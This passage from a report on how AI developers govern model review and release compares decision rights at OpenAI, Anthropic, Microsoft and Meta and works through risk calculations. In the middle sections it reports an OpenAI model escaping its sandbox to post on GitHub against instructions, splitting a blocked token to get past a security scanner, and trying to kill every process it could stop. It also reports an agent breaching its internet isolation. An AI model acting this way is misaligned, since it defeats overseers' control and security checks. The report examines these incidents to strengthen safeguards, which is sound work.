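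A request is weaker than an order, but the Delaware terms are the better guide to what OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may do, because they were a condition of the restructuring, while Kolter's testimony is better evidence of how it behaves. Management has apparently agreed each time, so there is no public example of the SSC having to insist.

It is harder to tell who could overrule the SSC. The Foundation's full board might be able to, since the SSC is one of its committees. The written consent in which the nonprofit's board set out the SSC's authority is not public. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release it and to explain which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions.

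Almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, had to be people who did not serve on the company's board.

Kolter was the only one until September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Christiano also joined the SSC and is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment seems to meet the requirement. He is also not an obvious ally of management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

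The SSC's greatest weakness may be its limited access to information. It can demand reports, but the Preparedness Framework does not require leadership to send it every SAG recommendation or to flag the ones leadership rejects. The newer framework requires OpenAI to present material changes to the framework to the SSC, but this informs the committee only about the rules, not about individual models. Months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, its models had found ways out of their test environment. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC.

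### Anthropic: two signatures and a trust

Anthropic's risk framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2, from May 2025, gave the final decisions to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job was to make sure that Anthropic designed and carried out the policy properly. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, took over that post in 2024.

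At Anthropic, a model with worrying results in biology would have gone through steps much like OpenAI's. Staff tested the model and wrote a capability report. If they could not rule out that it had reached a threshold, they also had to show in a second report that the stronger safeguards for that level were in place. Both reports went to Amodei and Kaplan, who decided whether the evidence was good enough and whether to deploy the model.

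The Responsible Scaling Officer therefore shared in the decision, unlike the SAG at OpenAI. The policy named both officials as decision-makers but gave no procedure for breaking a tie, so on a natural reading either could have held up a release. In practice, the role depended on a single person, a founder of the company and a colleague of the chief executive, so it offered less of an outside view than a committee might have.

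Anthropic had a firmer rule than OpenAI about informing the board. If the two officials decided to deploy a model, they first had to share the decision, the capability report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither body had to approve the model, but directors who disagreed would have known about the decision in time to object.

When Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the trust had five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors, and over time a majority. The trust is not a review committee, and it can influence a release only indirectly, by choosing directors who can question the chief executive or, in an extreme case, replace him. This is a slow way to resolve a dispute about an imminent release, but it may have more effect on how the chief executive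 approaches such disputes in general.

Under version 2.2 of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The commitment had not been absolute, because under version 2.2 Anthropic could lower the safeguards it required if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Version 3.0 also separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and introduced regular public reports on the risks of the company's models.

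Internal reviewers lost a rule they could cite, as Google's reviewers did when the company rewrote its AI principles. Someone who thinks the safeguards are inadequate now has to persuade the decision-makers that stopping is wise even if a competitor carries on. But regular risk reports let outsiders examine more of the company's reasoning, and the old rule may not have helped reviewers much if management would have abandoned it under pressure.

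### Microsoft: one route for products, another for powerful models

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019, writes company-wide rules and reviews difficult cases. Its main text is the Responsible AI Standard. The second version, published in June 2022, turned the company's six AI principles into specific requirements for product teams.

Under the 2022 Standard, a team that wanted to sell software for ranking job applicants, for example, would first write an impact assessment covering the system's intended uses, the people it would affect and the harm it might do. Reviewers in the team's own division had to approve the assessment. If the project met the criteria for a "sensitive use", the team also had to report it to the Office of Responsible AI, whose Sensitive Uses program could set further requirements.

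Most of the work stayed with the product divisions, and the central office concentrated on a smaller number of cases. A company with as many products as Microsoft could hardly review them all centrally. But the arrangement relies on teams to recognise and report their own sensitive projects. Microsoft reworked the Standard in 2026, so a team preparing a project now should not rely on the 2022 text.

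The office sits under the Responsible AI Council, which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, have led. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees the responsible AI programme as a whole. This gives directors a view of policy but little information about particular products.

In February 2025, Microsoft published separate rules for its most capable models, called the Frontier Governance Framework, a name OpenAI later chose for its own document. Staff assess a model's abilities before and after adding safeguards, then make a recommendation on deployment. They have to argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision.

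Microsoft's arrangement is close to OpenAI's, where advisers make recommendations and senior management decides. Microsoft gives more detail about the argument the advisers must make, and less about who they are. Because the executives can delegate the decision, the person who approves a model may rank some way below the executives mentioned in the framework.

Microsoft and OpenAI have also shared a review body, the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI said in 2023 approved either company's decision to deploy models above a certain level of capability. A partner with its own reputation at stake could be a tougher reviewer than a company's own staff, but it also stood to make money from the same models.

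### Meta: senior leaders for models, software for many products

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. The framework sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk levels based on whether they would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, mainly with cyber, chemical or biological weapons. Meta would stop developing a critical-risk model if it could not reduce the risk. It would not release a high-risk model, but could release a moderate-risk model with suitable safeguards.

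Experts from across Meta assessed the model, and a leadership team then reviewed the remaining risk. That team could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. The framework therefore gave the team a veto, as Google DeepMind does with its "appropriate governance function". Meta did not identify the team's members by name or title, so outsiders had much the same difficulty finding out who held the veto as they do at Google DeepMind.

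Few of Meta's launches are frontier models. New features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp go through a different review for risks to privacy and society. Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond reported for NPR in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, which would list the risks and the requirements the team had to meet. Before launch, the team would confirm for itself that it had met those requirements.

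Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. Internal documents that NPR reviewed showed that Meta was also considering automation for some sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

The plan has some merit, since human reviewers who see thousands of minor changes are likely to become bored or slow, and software can apply the same checklist every time. But someone must decide which launches are low-risk before anyone has looked at them closely. If that decision depends on the product team's own answers, a team in a hurry has a good reason to describe its feature as routine. Human review of a random sample of the automated decisions would show how often this happened.

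The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had published even less. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers in July 2025, neither had a public safety framework that would let an outsider work out who approves a model.

### Decision rights compared

The entries for Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta follow the dated versions described above, and later versions may differ.

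| Body | Standard applied | Advice or veto | Who can overrule it | Duty to tell the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Advice on release; approves threat models and settles which models the framework covers | Chief executive or designee | None in Appendix B |
| OpenAI: chief executive or designee | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Final decision by management | The board; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Must supply reports if the committee asks |
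| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Safety and security under OpenAI's mission, even where risk thresholds permit release | Veto | Unclear; possibly the Foundation's full board | Is itself a committee of the Foundation's board |
| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, 2025 | Joint decision | The board, through its general authority over management | Must share a decision to deploy with the board and the trust beforehand |
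| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company's public-benefit purpose | Neither; elects directors | Not applicable to single releases | Not applicable |
| Microsoft: Office of Responsible AI | Responsible AI Standard, 2022 | Sets requirements for sensitive uses | Senior management | A board committee oversees the programme in general |
| Microsoft: executive officers or delegates | Frontier Governance Framework, 2025 | Final decision on deployment | The board, through its general authority over management | A board committee oversees the programme in general |
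| Meta: leadership team | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Final decision on release | Not specified | Not specified |

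## Deciding which projects come before the committee

Suppose a team at an AI developer is writing software to decide which hospital patients get the earliest appointments. The team may ask for a review, or a company rule may require one. Someone then assesses the project's risk. If the risk looks low, the project goes ahead under the company's standard requirements. Otherwise it goes to specialists, such as privacy lawyers or doctors, and the full committee takes any case they cannot settle.

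Mistakes at this stage are hard to find later because they leave little or no record. Someone can reopen the committee's file on a project it wrongly approved, but there is no file on a project that nobody referred, and the only record of one that a busy sorter cleared may be a ticked box.

Companies find projects to review in three main ways. They wait for teams to ask, list the uses that require a referral, or test what a model can do.

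### Waiting for teams to ask

In 2022 Google relied heavily on teams to request reviews of their own projects. The main place to request an ethics review of a new AI application was an internal website, where the staff who ran the AI Principles reviews also kept guidance and case studies. Google reported that the reviewers completed hundreds of reviews that year, and that the teams behind Assistant, Ads, YouTube and Search had all requested them. The researchers who built the Wikipedia dataset on gender also requested a review, along with fairness testing.

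A team that asks for help is likely to be candid, and it knows things about the project that a form wouldn't reveal. But the dataset team was already studying bias, so it was unusually likely to ask. Other teams may have no reason to visit the website because they don't see a problem, or may have reason to avoid it because they found one a week before launch.

Google used training to encourage requests for review. By the end of 2022 it had 423 volunteers in 98 offices who advised on the principles and looked for problems in products. It also concentrated reviews on topics it considered sensitive at the time, such as surveillance and synthetic media. Some divisions, including Cloud and Health, had their own reviews. None of this shows how many projects should have been submitted for review but were not, so the "hundreds" that were could be most of Google's risky AI work that year or a small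 part of it.

### Listing uses that require a referral

Microsoft makes referral compulsory for certain uses. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), staff must report a system for Sensitive Uses review if its "foreseeable use or misuse" meets any of three criteria:

- It could have "a consequential impact on an individual's legal status or life opportunities". Microsoft's example is a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
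- It could present a risk of "significant physical or psychological injury", as a workplace safety alert system might.
- It could "restrict, infringe upon, or undermine the ability to realize an individual's human rights". Cameras with image recognition in public spaces, for example, could limit people's right to assemble.

The hospital software clearly meets the first criterion and probably the second, since a patient who waits too long may get worse. Because the wording includes "misuse", a team also cannot avoid review by pointing out that the product's intended use is harmless.

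Microsoft has two related categories, restricted uses and unsupported uses. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) defines restricted uses as those "subject to specific restrictions, typically on AI development or deployment", which is nearly circular. The Office of Responsible AI draws up the list of restricted uses and updates it periodically, but the report does not include it. Unsupported uses are foreseeable uses that Microsoft did not design or evaluate the system for, or that it recommends customers avoid.

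When the EU's bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, Microsoft added restricted uses to match them. It also sent its engineering teams questions to find out whether any existing system might involve a banned practice. Experts read the answers and followed up where they were unclear. The questions are still in the software that teams use to document new AI systems, so screening doesn't depend on teams volunteering their projects.

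The latest figures are in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). The Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly a quarter of the just over 1,900 it has received since 2019. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or other systems that act with some autonomy. Nearly 30% were custom products, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences.

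Over the same period, staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for review before release. Microsoft has automated part of the sorting. An employee answers a few factual questions, and the software sends the project to the matching set of requirements. Factual questions make sense here because a team can misjudge whether its product is "high-risk" but should know whether a hospital will use it to rank patients. Microsoft has also added quality checks to the sorting.

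A list of uses works badly for anything its writers did not foresee. In 2025 Microsoft started an Emerging Technologies program to give teams early guidance on abilities that formal policy might not yet cover, such as memory that carries over between conversations or agents that operate a computer as a person would. A list also works badly for a general-purpose model, which has no particular use until someone builds a product with it.

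### Testing what a model can do

For powerful models, developers can use test results to trigger a review, as OpenAI does with its preset scores. Microsoft sends a model for further review if it poses a high or critical risk in weapons, cyberattacks or advanced autonomy. A trigger based on test results does not depend on a team's candour or on guesses about what customers will do.

A test result depends on how well the testers get the model to perform. Better tools or instructions may later bring out abilities that the first test missed, so OpenAI treats a one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

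The hospital software would probably never trigger this kind of review, because it could run on a modest model that knows little about weapons. It could still send the wrong patients to the back of the queue. Capability tests can also miss bad behaviour in a very capable model if they measure what it can do rather than what it tends to do when left alone.

### How many harmful projects escape

The numbers in this example are invented. A company starts 2,000 AI projects in a year, and 100 of them would do serious harm unless someone changed or stopped them. The sorting step sends 400 projects to the committee and clears the other 1,600. The committee catches 90% of the harmful projects it sees.

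| Share of harmful projects that sorting misses | Never reach the committee | Reach it but slip through | Total that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 20% | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| 40% | 40 | 6 | 46 |

Suppose a company has 100 harmful projects, sorting fails to send 20% of them to the committee, and the committee misses 10% of those it reviews. Then 28 harmful projects get through. A perfect committee would reduce that to 20, while halving the sorting errors would reduce it to 19. A company in this position should probably improve its intake form before adding another expert to the committee.

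The company would not know its error rate, though. It could estimate the rate by fully reviewing a random sample of cleared projects, but only 20 of the 1,600 are harmful, so a sample of 40 has about a 60% chance of containing none. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence that the error rate is low. A sample of 200 would include at least one about 93% of the time, but would increase the committee's workload by half.

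### Choosing when to review

A project can come before reviewers more than once, and they can change different things each time.

| Stage | What reviewers can still change | What they do not yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The question, the data and the partners | What the team will find or build |
| Training | The safeguards around the model, and whether training continues | How the model behaves in everyday work |
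| Internal deployment | Which staff and systems can use the model | How strangers will misuse it |
| Publication | How much detail the team reveals | Who will build on the result |
| Release | Who gets access, and with what filters | What happens at scale |

In 2022, Google reviewed projects from the definition of the problem through to monitoring after launch. LaMDA, an early conversational model, had gone through eleven reviews by then. Reviewers had warned that Google's image generators, Parti and Imagen, could produce deepfakes and other harmful pictures, so Google at first blocked all images of people, even for staff testing the tools internally. Staff were disappointed because other companies' tools had no such block. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces, showed that existing software could detect the photorealistic ones, and relaxed the rule to allow images of people whose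 faces were not photorealistic.

Training is harder to review at scheduled meetings. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training exercise got around its isolation from the internet and sent a question to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

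A committee that meets every two weeks, as DeepMind's did in 2022, cannot respond to an event like this in time. But it can decide beforehand which events must stop a training run and who may restart it. The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed later that month for training runs would be a step toward this.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described what happened when some of the company's staff began to use the model.

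OpenAI had limited and monitored this use, but the model still behaved in ways that existing tests had not detected. It often kept looking for a way around security restrictions, whereas earlier models usually stopped and reported back.

In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off such sites, and submitted the result to GitHub.

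In another case, the model was supposed to solve a problem but found that other systems had submitted private solutions, and it tried to get them. When a security scanner blocked its access token, a digital key, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. It wrote, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to do better. It also built a monitor that follows the whole task, because each step can look harmless on its own. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. Staff could also see more clearly what the model had done.

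OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

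OpenAI concludes that developers should deploy models gradually, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. The case partly supports this. Limited use exposed the problems while few people had access, but by then the model had already posted on a public website, so the trial was less contained than OpenAI had intended. There is also little evidence that the fix works. OpenAI did few reruns, gave no figures, and acknowledged that the model would not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour.

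OpenAI does not say who decided to pause access or to restore it. An intake process should specify in advance who makes these decisions. It should also require a new review after a serious incident, even if the model has passed every earlier check.

### Models that stay inside the company

If a company reviews models only when it plans to release them, it never reviews the ones it keeps in house. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources who worry that AI is outrunning human control. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers but does little about what the model might do when staff use it.

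The July attack on Hugging Face, a separate incident, mainly involved an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, as 日本時事新聞 notes. A launch review would therefore never have covered that model.

OpenAI's written rules cover internal use unevenly. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical threshold. The newer OpenAI framework, from May 2026, applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. By August, OpenAI was warning that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable.

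OpenAI addressed the gap more directly on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the next stage begins. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI tests a model's alignment, and how easily people can monitor it, before staff may use it outside the sandbox. Some of these tests replay records of real work from Codex, the company's coding assistant. A model deployed internally can reach the internet and the company's Slack and source code, so OpenAI treats the move to internal deployment as a major change in risk.

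This is a much better trigger for review than release, because it comes just before the model gains access to things it could damage. The full Safety Advisory Group may still not see every case, since OpenAI says only that the group may examine the decisions at each stage.

### Research results

Research is the hardest work to refer, partly because a proposal often doesn't name a specific use. Microsoft's MatterGen, for example, generates designs for new materials, which could end up in batteries, magnets or fuel cells. For scientific projects with many possible applications, Microsoft says its Sensitive Uses reviews usually begin with a detailed account of how someone could cause harm with the work. The reviewers then use this account to design safeguards for the research and any later deployment. The account will be partly guesswork at the proposal stage, so the committee should review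 the project again when the team has its first surprising result.

The committee may then have little time. A company can describe a model publicly without releasing it, as Google did in 2022 when it explained Imagen's design but decided not to release the model without further safeguards. A method that fits in a few lines of code is much harder to hold back. After OpenAI's model posted its training method on GitHub, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had read the submission during an outside evaluation.

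## Weighing a project against the principles

A review committee has to apply broad principles, such as "be socially beneficial", to a particular piece of software. In a method Google published in 2022, reviewers estimate how much harm a project could do and how much of that harm safeguards would prevent, then weigh the remaining harm against the project's possible benefits.

Google has since rewritten its principles and reorganised the teams that apply them, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the method survives. The method is still worth learning because Google's current principles keep the balancing test from 2018, and any committee that applies such a test has to take these steps in some form, even if only mentally.

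### Google's method

In 2022, the central team that ran Google's AI Principles reviews adopted a risk assessment framework. The team borrowed parts of it from the company's existing compliance and enterprise risk practices, and intended it to cover a product's whole life.

Reviewers started by naming the ways a product could hurt people. They used a taxonomy of harms that social scientists, engineers and ethics staff had compiled from academic research, publications by non-governmental organisations, government guidance and hundreds of analyses from Google's own reviews. With a shared list, two reviewers of similar products are more likely to identify the same harms. For the hospital software in the previous section, which decides who gets the earliest appointments, the list should help a reviewer identify at least two harms. A patient who needs urgent care could get a late appointment, and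 this could happen more often to patients from one ethnic group.

The reviewers then estimated the inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguard. Google defined risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency:

risk = magnitude × likelihood × frequency

In one practical reading, magnitude is the damage from a single mistake, likelihood is the chance that any one use of the product leads to that mistake, and frequency is the number of uses in a year. Multiplying the three gives the expected damage per year. Frequency is easy to forget, but a mistake that happens once in a million uses would happen about a hundred times a day in a product used a hundred million times a day.

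Estimating a product's risk without safeguards shows the committee how heavily the company would be relying on them, even if nobody plans to release the product that way. A harmless product and a dangerous one with an excellent filter may look equally safe at launch, but the dangerous one would be disastrous if its filter failed.

Next, the reviewers matched each risk to a suitable safeguard. This makes it harder for a team to address one risk with a safeguard designed for another. For instance, encrypting the hospital's records does not help a patient whom the software has ranked too low.

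Someone has to decide whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is acceptable. Google gave its reviewers less help with this decision. It hoped the framework would lead to "clearer standards of acceptable risk", which suggests that its standards in 2022 were not very clear.

Google also told reviewers to consider the harm of not launching. An AI system that helps specialists diagnose a disease may raise worries about fairness or privacy, but patients may suffer if they never get it. A committee can easily overlook these patients, because hardly anyone complains about a product that never appeared. However, a product team eager to launch can abuse this step, since nobody can check a benefit that has not happened yet. The committee should also count each benefit only once, because the patients the software would save are the same people who would suffer if the company withheld it.

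### A worked release decision

Here is how the method might work for the hospital software, with made-up figures:

- The software ranks 500,000 patients a year.
- When it ranks an urgent patient too low and the delay does lasting damage, the patient loses two years of healthy life on average.
- The developers expect this to happen to 1 patient in 10,000.

The inherent risk is 2 × 1/10,000 × 500,000, or 100 years of healthy life lost each year. As a safeguard, nurses will recheck every patient whom the software ranks low, and the developers expect them to catch 80% of the dangerous mistakes. That would leave a residual risk of 20 years of healthy life lost each year, spread across ten badly harmed patients.

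The software should also get many urgent patients to a doctor sooner than the hospital's current waiting list does. The developers estimate this gain at 60 years of healthy life per year. Google's principles require benefits to outweigh risks "substantially" but do not give a number, so the committee has settled on a ratio of at least two to one.

| What the committee assumes | Residual risk (years lost) | Benefit counted (years gained) | Decision |
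|---|---|---|---|
| It looks only at harm, and accepts at most 10 years lost | 20 | None | Refuse |
| It also counts the benefit that patients would forgo without the software | 20 | 60 | Release |
| The mistake is ten times as likely, at 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 60 | Refuse |
| The mistake is as likely as the developers think, but nurses catch only half | 50 | 60 | Refuse |

Counting the forgone benefit changes the decision from refusal to release, but a tenfold change in one likelihood changes it back to refusal. In the last row, the software would still do more good than harm, but not substantially more.

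The committee does not need to know the exact likelihood, only whether it is above or below about 1 in 6,700. At that rate the residual risk reaches 30 years and, if everything else stays the same, the decision changes. This is hard to establish. Suppose a pilot with 3,000 patients finds no harm from a mistake that the nurses would have had to catch. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be only about a 5% chance of this result, so the committee can largely rule out that rate. But at 1 in 5,000, which is still high enough for a refusal, the same result would occur more than half the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 6,700, the company would need about 20,000 patients with no such harm.

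A longer pilot can also harm patients by delaying the software. Suppose the pilot takes six months and the committee is unsure whether to believe the developers' estimate or the tenfold higher one. If the developers are right, patients lose a net 20 years of healthy life by waiting. If the higher estimate is right, they lose a net 70 if the software is released immediately. On those figures alone, the committee should wait if it sees more than about a 22% chance that the higher estimate is correct. Nobody can calculate that chance precisely, but a committee can debate whether it is nearer 5% or 50%.

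Totals can also hide who is harmed. If most of the ten harmed patients speak little English, the residual risk is still 20 years, but the software has a problem under any principle against unfair bias. The reviewers should repeat the calculation for the groups they are most worried about.

### Google's test for surveillance

Google's 2018 ban on some kinds of surveillance was meant to rule out projects before any weighing, but it depended on international norms that the company had not identified. Google's human rights team therefore worked with Business for Social Responsibility, an outside organisation that specialises in business and human rights, to survey existing ethical standards. Google concluded that any acceptable surveillance technology must meet at least four requirements from human rights law and practice: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality.

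In 2022 Google was trying out a three-step test to help reviewers apply this:

1. **End use.** Reviewers look at what the technology will observe and where. Watching one suspect differs from watching a crowd, and a camera at home raises different problems from one at work or in the street.
2. **User.** Reviewers consider whether a government, a company or an individual will use the technology, and whose rights conflict. Google's example was contact tracing by governments during the COVID-19 pandemic, which might be more acceptable than similar tracking in normal times.
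3. **Safeguards.** The company can restrict use by contract, for example by making face blurring mandatory. It can also train the people who will interpret the results, and check later whether customers are using the technology as agreed.

Software that counts people on railway platforms shows why the order makes sense. If a train company wanted it to prevent overcrowding, reviewers would probably approve it with all faces blurred. If the police wanted to use it to follow one person from station to station, the end use and the user would both be different, and blurring would defeat the purpose. The reviewers would have to find other safeguards, such as a court order for each search, or turn the police down. The code might be almost the same in both cases, so a reviewer who examined only the model would miss the difference.

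Google applied its emerging framework to Dynamic World, a dataset that uses machine learning and satellite images to show land use in near real time. Google intended the dataset for environmental and social research, and wrote that the framework was pivotal in explaining "how social benefit outweighs the potential for harm".

That is a balancing test, although the published principle was a ban, so the ban was evidently less absolute in practice than as written. Some weighing is hard to avoid, because judging whether surveillance is proportionate requires considering what it achieves. Google also acknowledged that norms differ between countries and change quickly, and that governments sometimes look to companies for precedents, so a company in that position is partly judging itself by norms it helped to create.

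### Prohibitions and balancing tests

With a firm prohibition, the reviewer only has to decide whether a project falls into a forbidden category. Nobody needs to estimate how likely harm is, and the team can't win approval by promising bigger benefits. This makes prohibitions especially useful when a lot of money is at stake. Staff can also tell before they start whether a project is prohibited, and outsiders can more easily recognise a breach.

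Microsoft still has rules of this kind. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company checks third-party AI applications for restricted and sensitive uses before deploying them. It blocks restricted deployments and sends sensitive ones to review. The restrictions that match EU bans are more durable than a voluntary promise, because the legal duty remains even if Microsoft changes its own rules.

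Prohibitions fail in borderline cases. Google's old weapons clause depended on a technology's "principal purpose", which a general-purpose model does not have. Prohibitions also block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. A ban on face recognition in public places would stop both a tool for finding lost children and one for tracking protesters. And a company can delete a voluntary prohibition when it becomes inconvenient, as Google did with its whole list in 2025.

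A balancing test can handle projects that no list foresaw, and it makes the committee consider the people a refusal would hurt. But most of the inputs come from the team that wants to launch. In the hospital example, modest optimism about the nurses would have changed the result, and a committee with no staff of its own might never have noticed.

The other weakness is vagueness. One way to test a principle for this is to look for a project that the company could plausibly build and the principle would exclude. Google's old weapons clause passes because it would exclude a guided missile. "Collaborative progress, together", from the 2025 principles, does not seem to exclude anything. The 2025 balancing test excludes projects whose harms the company believes to be nearly as large as their benefits, but few teams would bring such a project to a committee or describe it that way if they did.

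A committee can make a vague principle more useful by treating its past decisions as precedents. A reviewer who can point to a similar project that the committee refused last year has a much stronger argument than one who can only quote the principle. Google partly took this approach when it based guidelines for its four excluded areas on trends in a growing library of cases, along with outside research and expert advice. Staff on an internal ethics fellowship also wrote fictional cases about problems such as deepfakes and misinformation, which the review teams consulted when making decisions.

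### Capability thresholds

Balancing benefits against harms works worst for rare catastrophes. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 10,000 people, the expected toll is one death a year. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is ten. The committee could not learn from a pilot which estimate is right.

With a capability threshold, reviewers do not need that number before they act, because the safeguards depend on what the model can do.

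OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as severe harm, sorts models into tiers by what they can do:

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological, chemical and similar weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps about as much as public sources do, or gives technical help with known methods | Offers little beyond a search engine, or minor help to experts | Completes multi-step tasks but falls short of expert humans; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
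| 2 | Lets small groups attack on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks; can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process itself with laboratory equipment | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; so stealthy that monitors cannot rule out that it has escaped human control |

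OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has no comparable tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and thinks monitoring after release may work better for that risk than testing beforehand.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, test scores alone do not determine which tier a model has reached. A low score can help rule out a tier, but OpenAI says a high one does not establish that the model has reached it, so staff make what the company calls a "holistic judgment". They also have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. Thresholds still let a company decide, before it has a finished model to sell, which abilities should worry it.

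In August 2026, OpenAI applied a similar threshold from its older Preparedness Framework, the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which has almost the same wording as Tier 3 above. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and said it would bring in government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model.

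The best argument for thresholds is that OpenAI took these steps before it had proof. In the hospital example, the committee could defend either of two answers because it was unsure of a likelihood, but here uncertainty was a reason to add safeguards.

Astra was designated Critical, the highest threshold, in September, which led to conditions on its release rather than a refusal. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but open its full cyber abilities only to a limited group of testers.

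A company can also change the consequences of crossing a threshold. Before April 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Its revised framework allowed the release of "high" risk models with appropriate safeguards, and OpenAI said it would consider releasing a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

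Some harms are not covered by any threshold. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. This leaves out the hospital software, for example, which would badly harm ten patients a year, one at a time and in different clinics, so no single incident would come near 50 deaths.

OpenAI seems to accept part of this criticism. In August it wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". By late September it was describing safety cases for training as something to work towards, while admitting that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Since developers have to make the whole argument in a safety case, they are at least partly responsible for finding dangers that nobody wrote a test for.

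A committee can combine different kinds of rule. It could check the prohibitions first, because that is quickest, then test for capabilities that might cause a catastrophe, and use balancing for everything else, which would probably still be most of its work.

### The AlphaFold reviews

Companies have described a handful of reviews in enough detail to show how they weighed real projects. They chose which reviews to describe, and they have little reason to publicise one that went badly. Most of these cases also ended in some kind of release, so they are better evidence of what a review can do than of what it usually does. Published refusals are rare, but Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft vetoed a California police department's request for real-time face recognition through body-worn and dashboard cameras, calling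 that use "premature".

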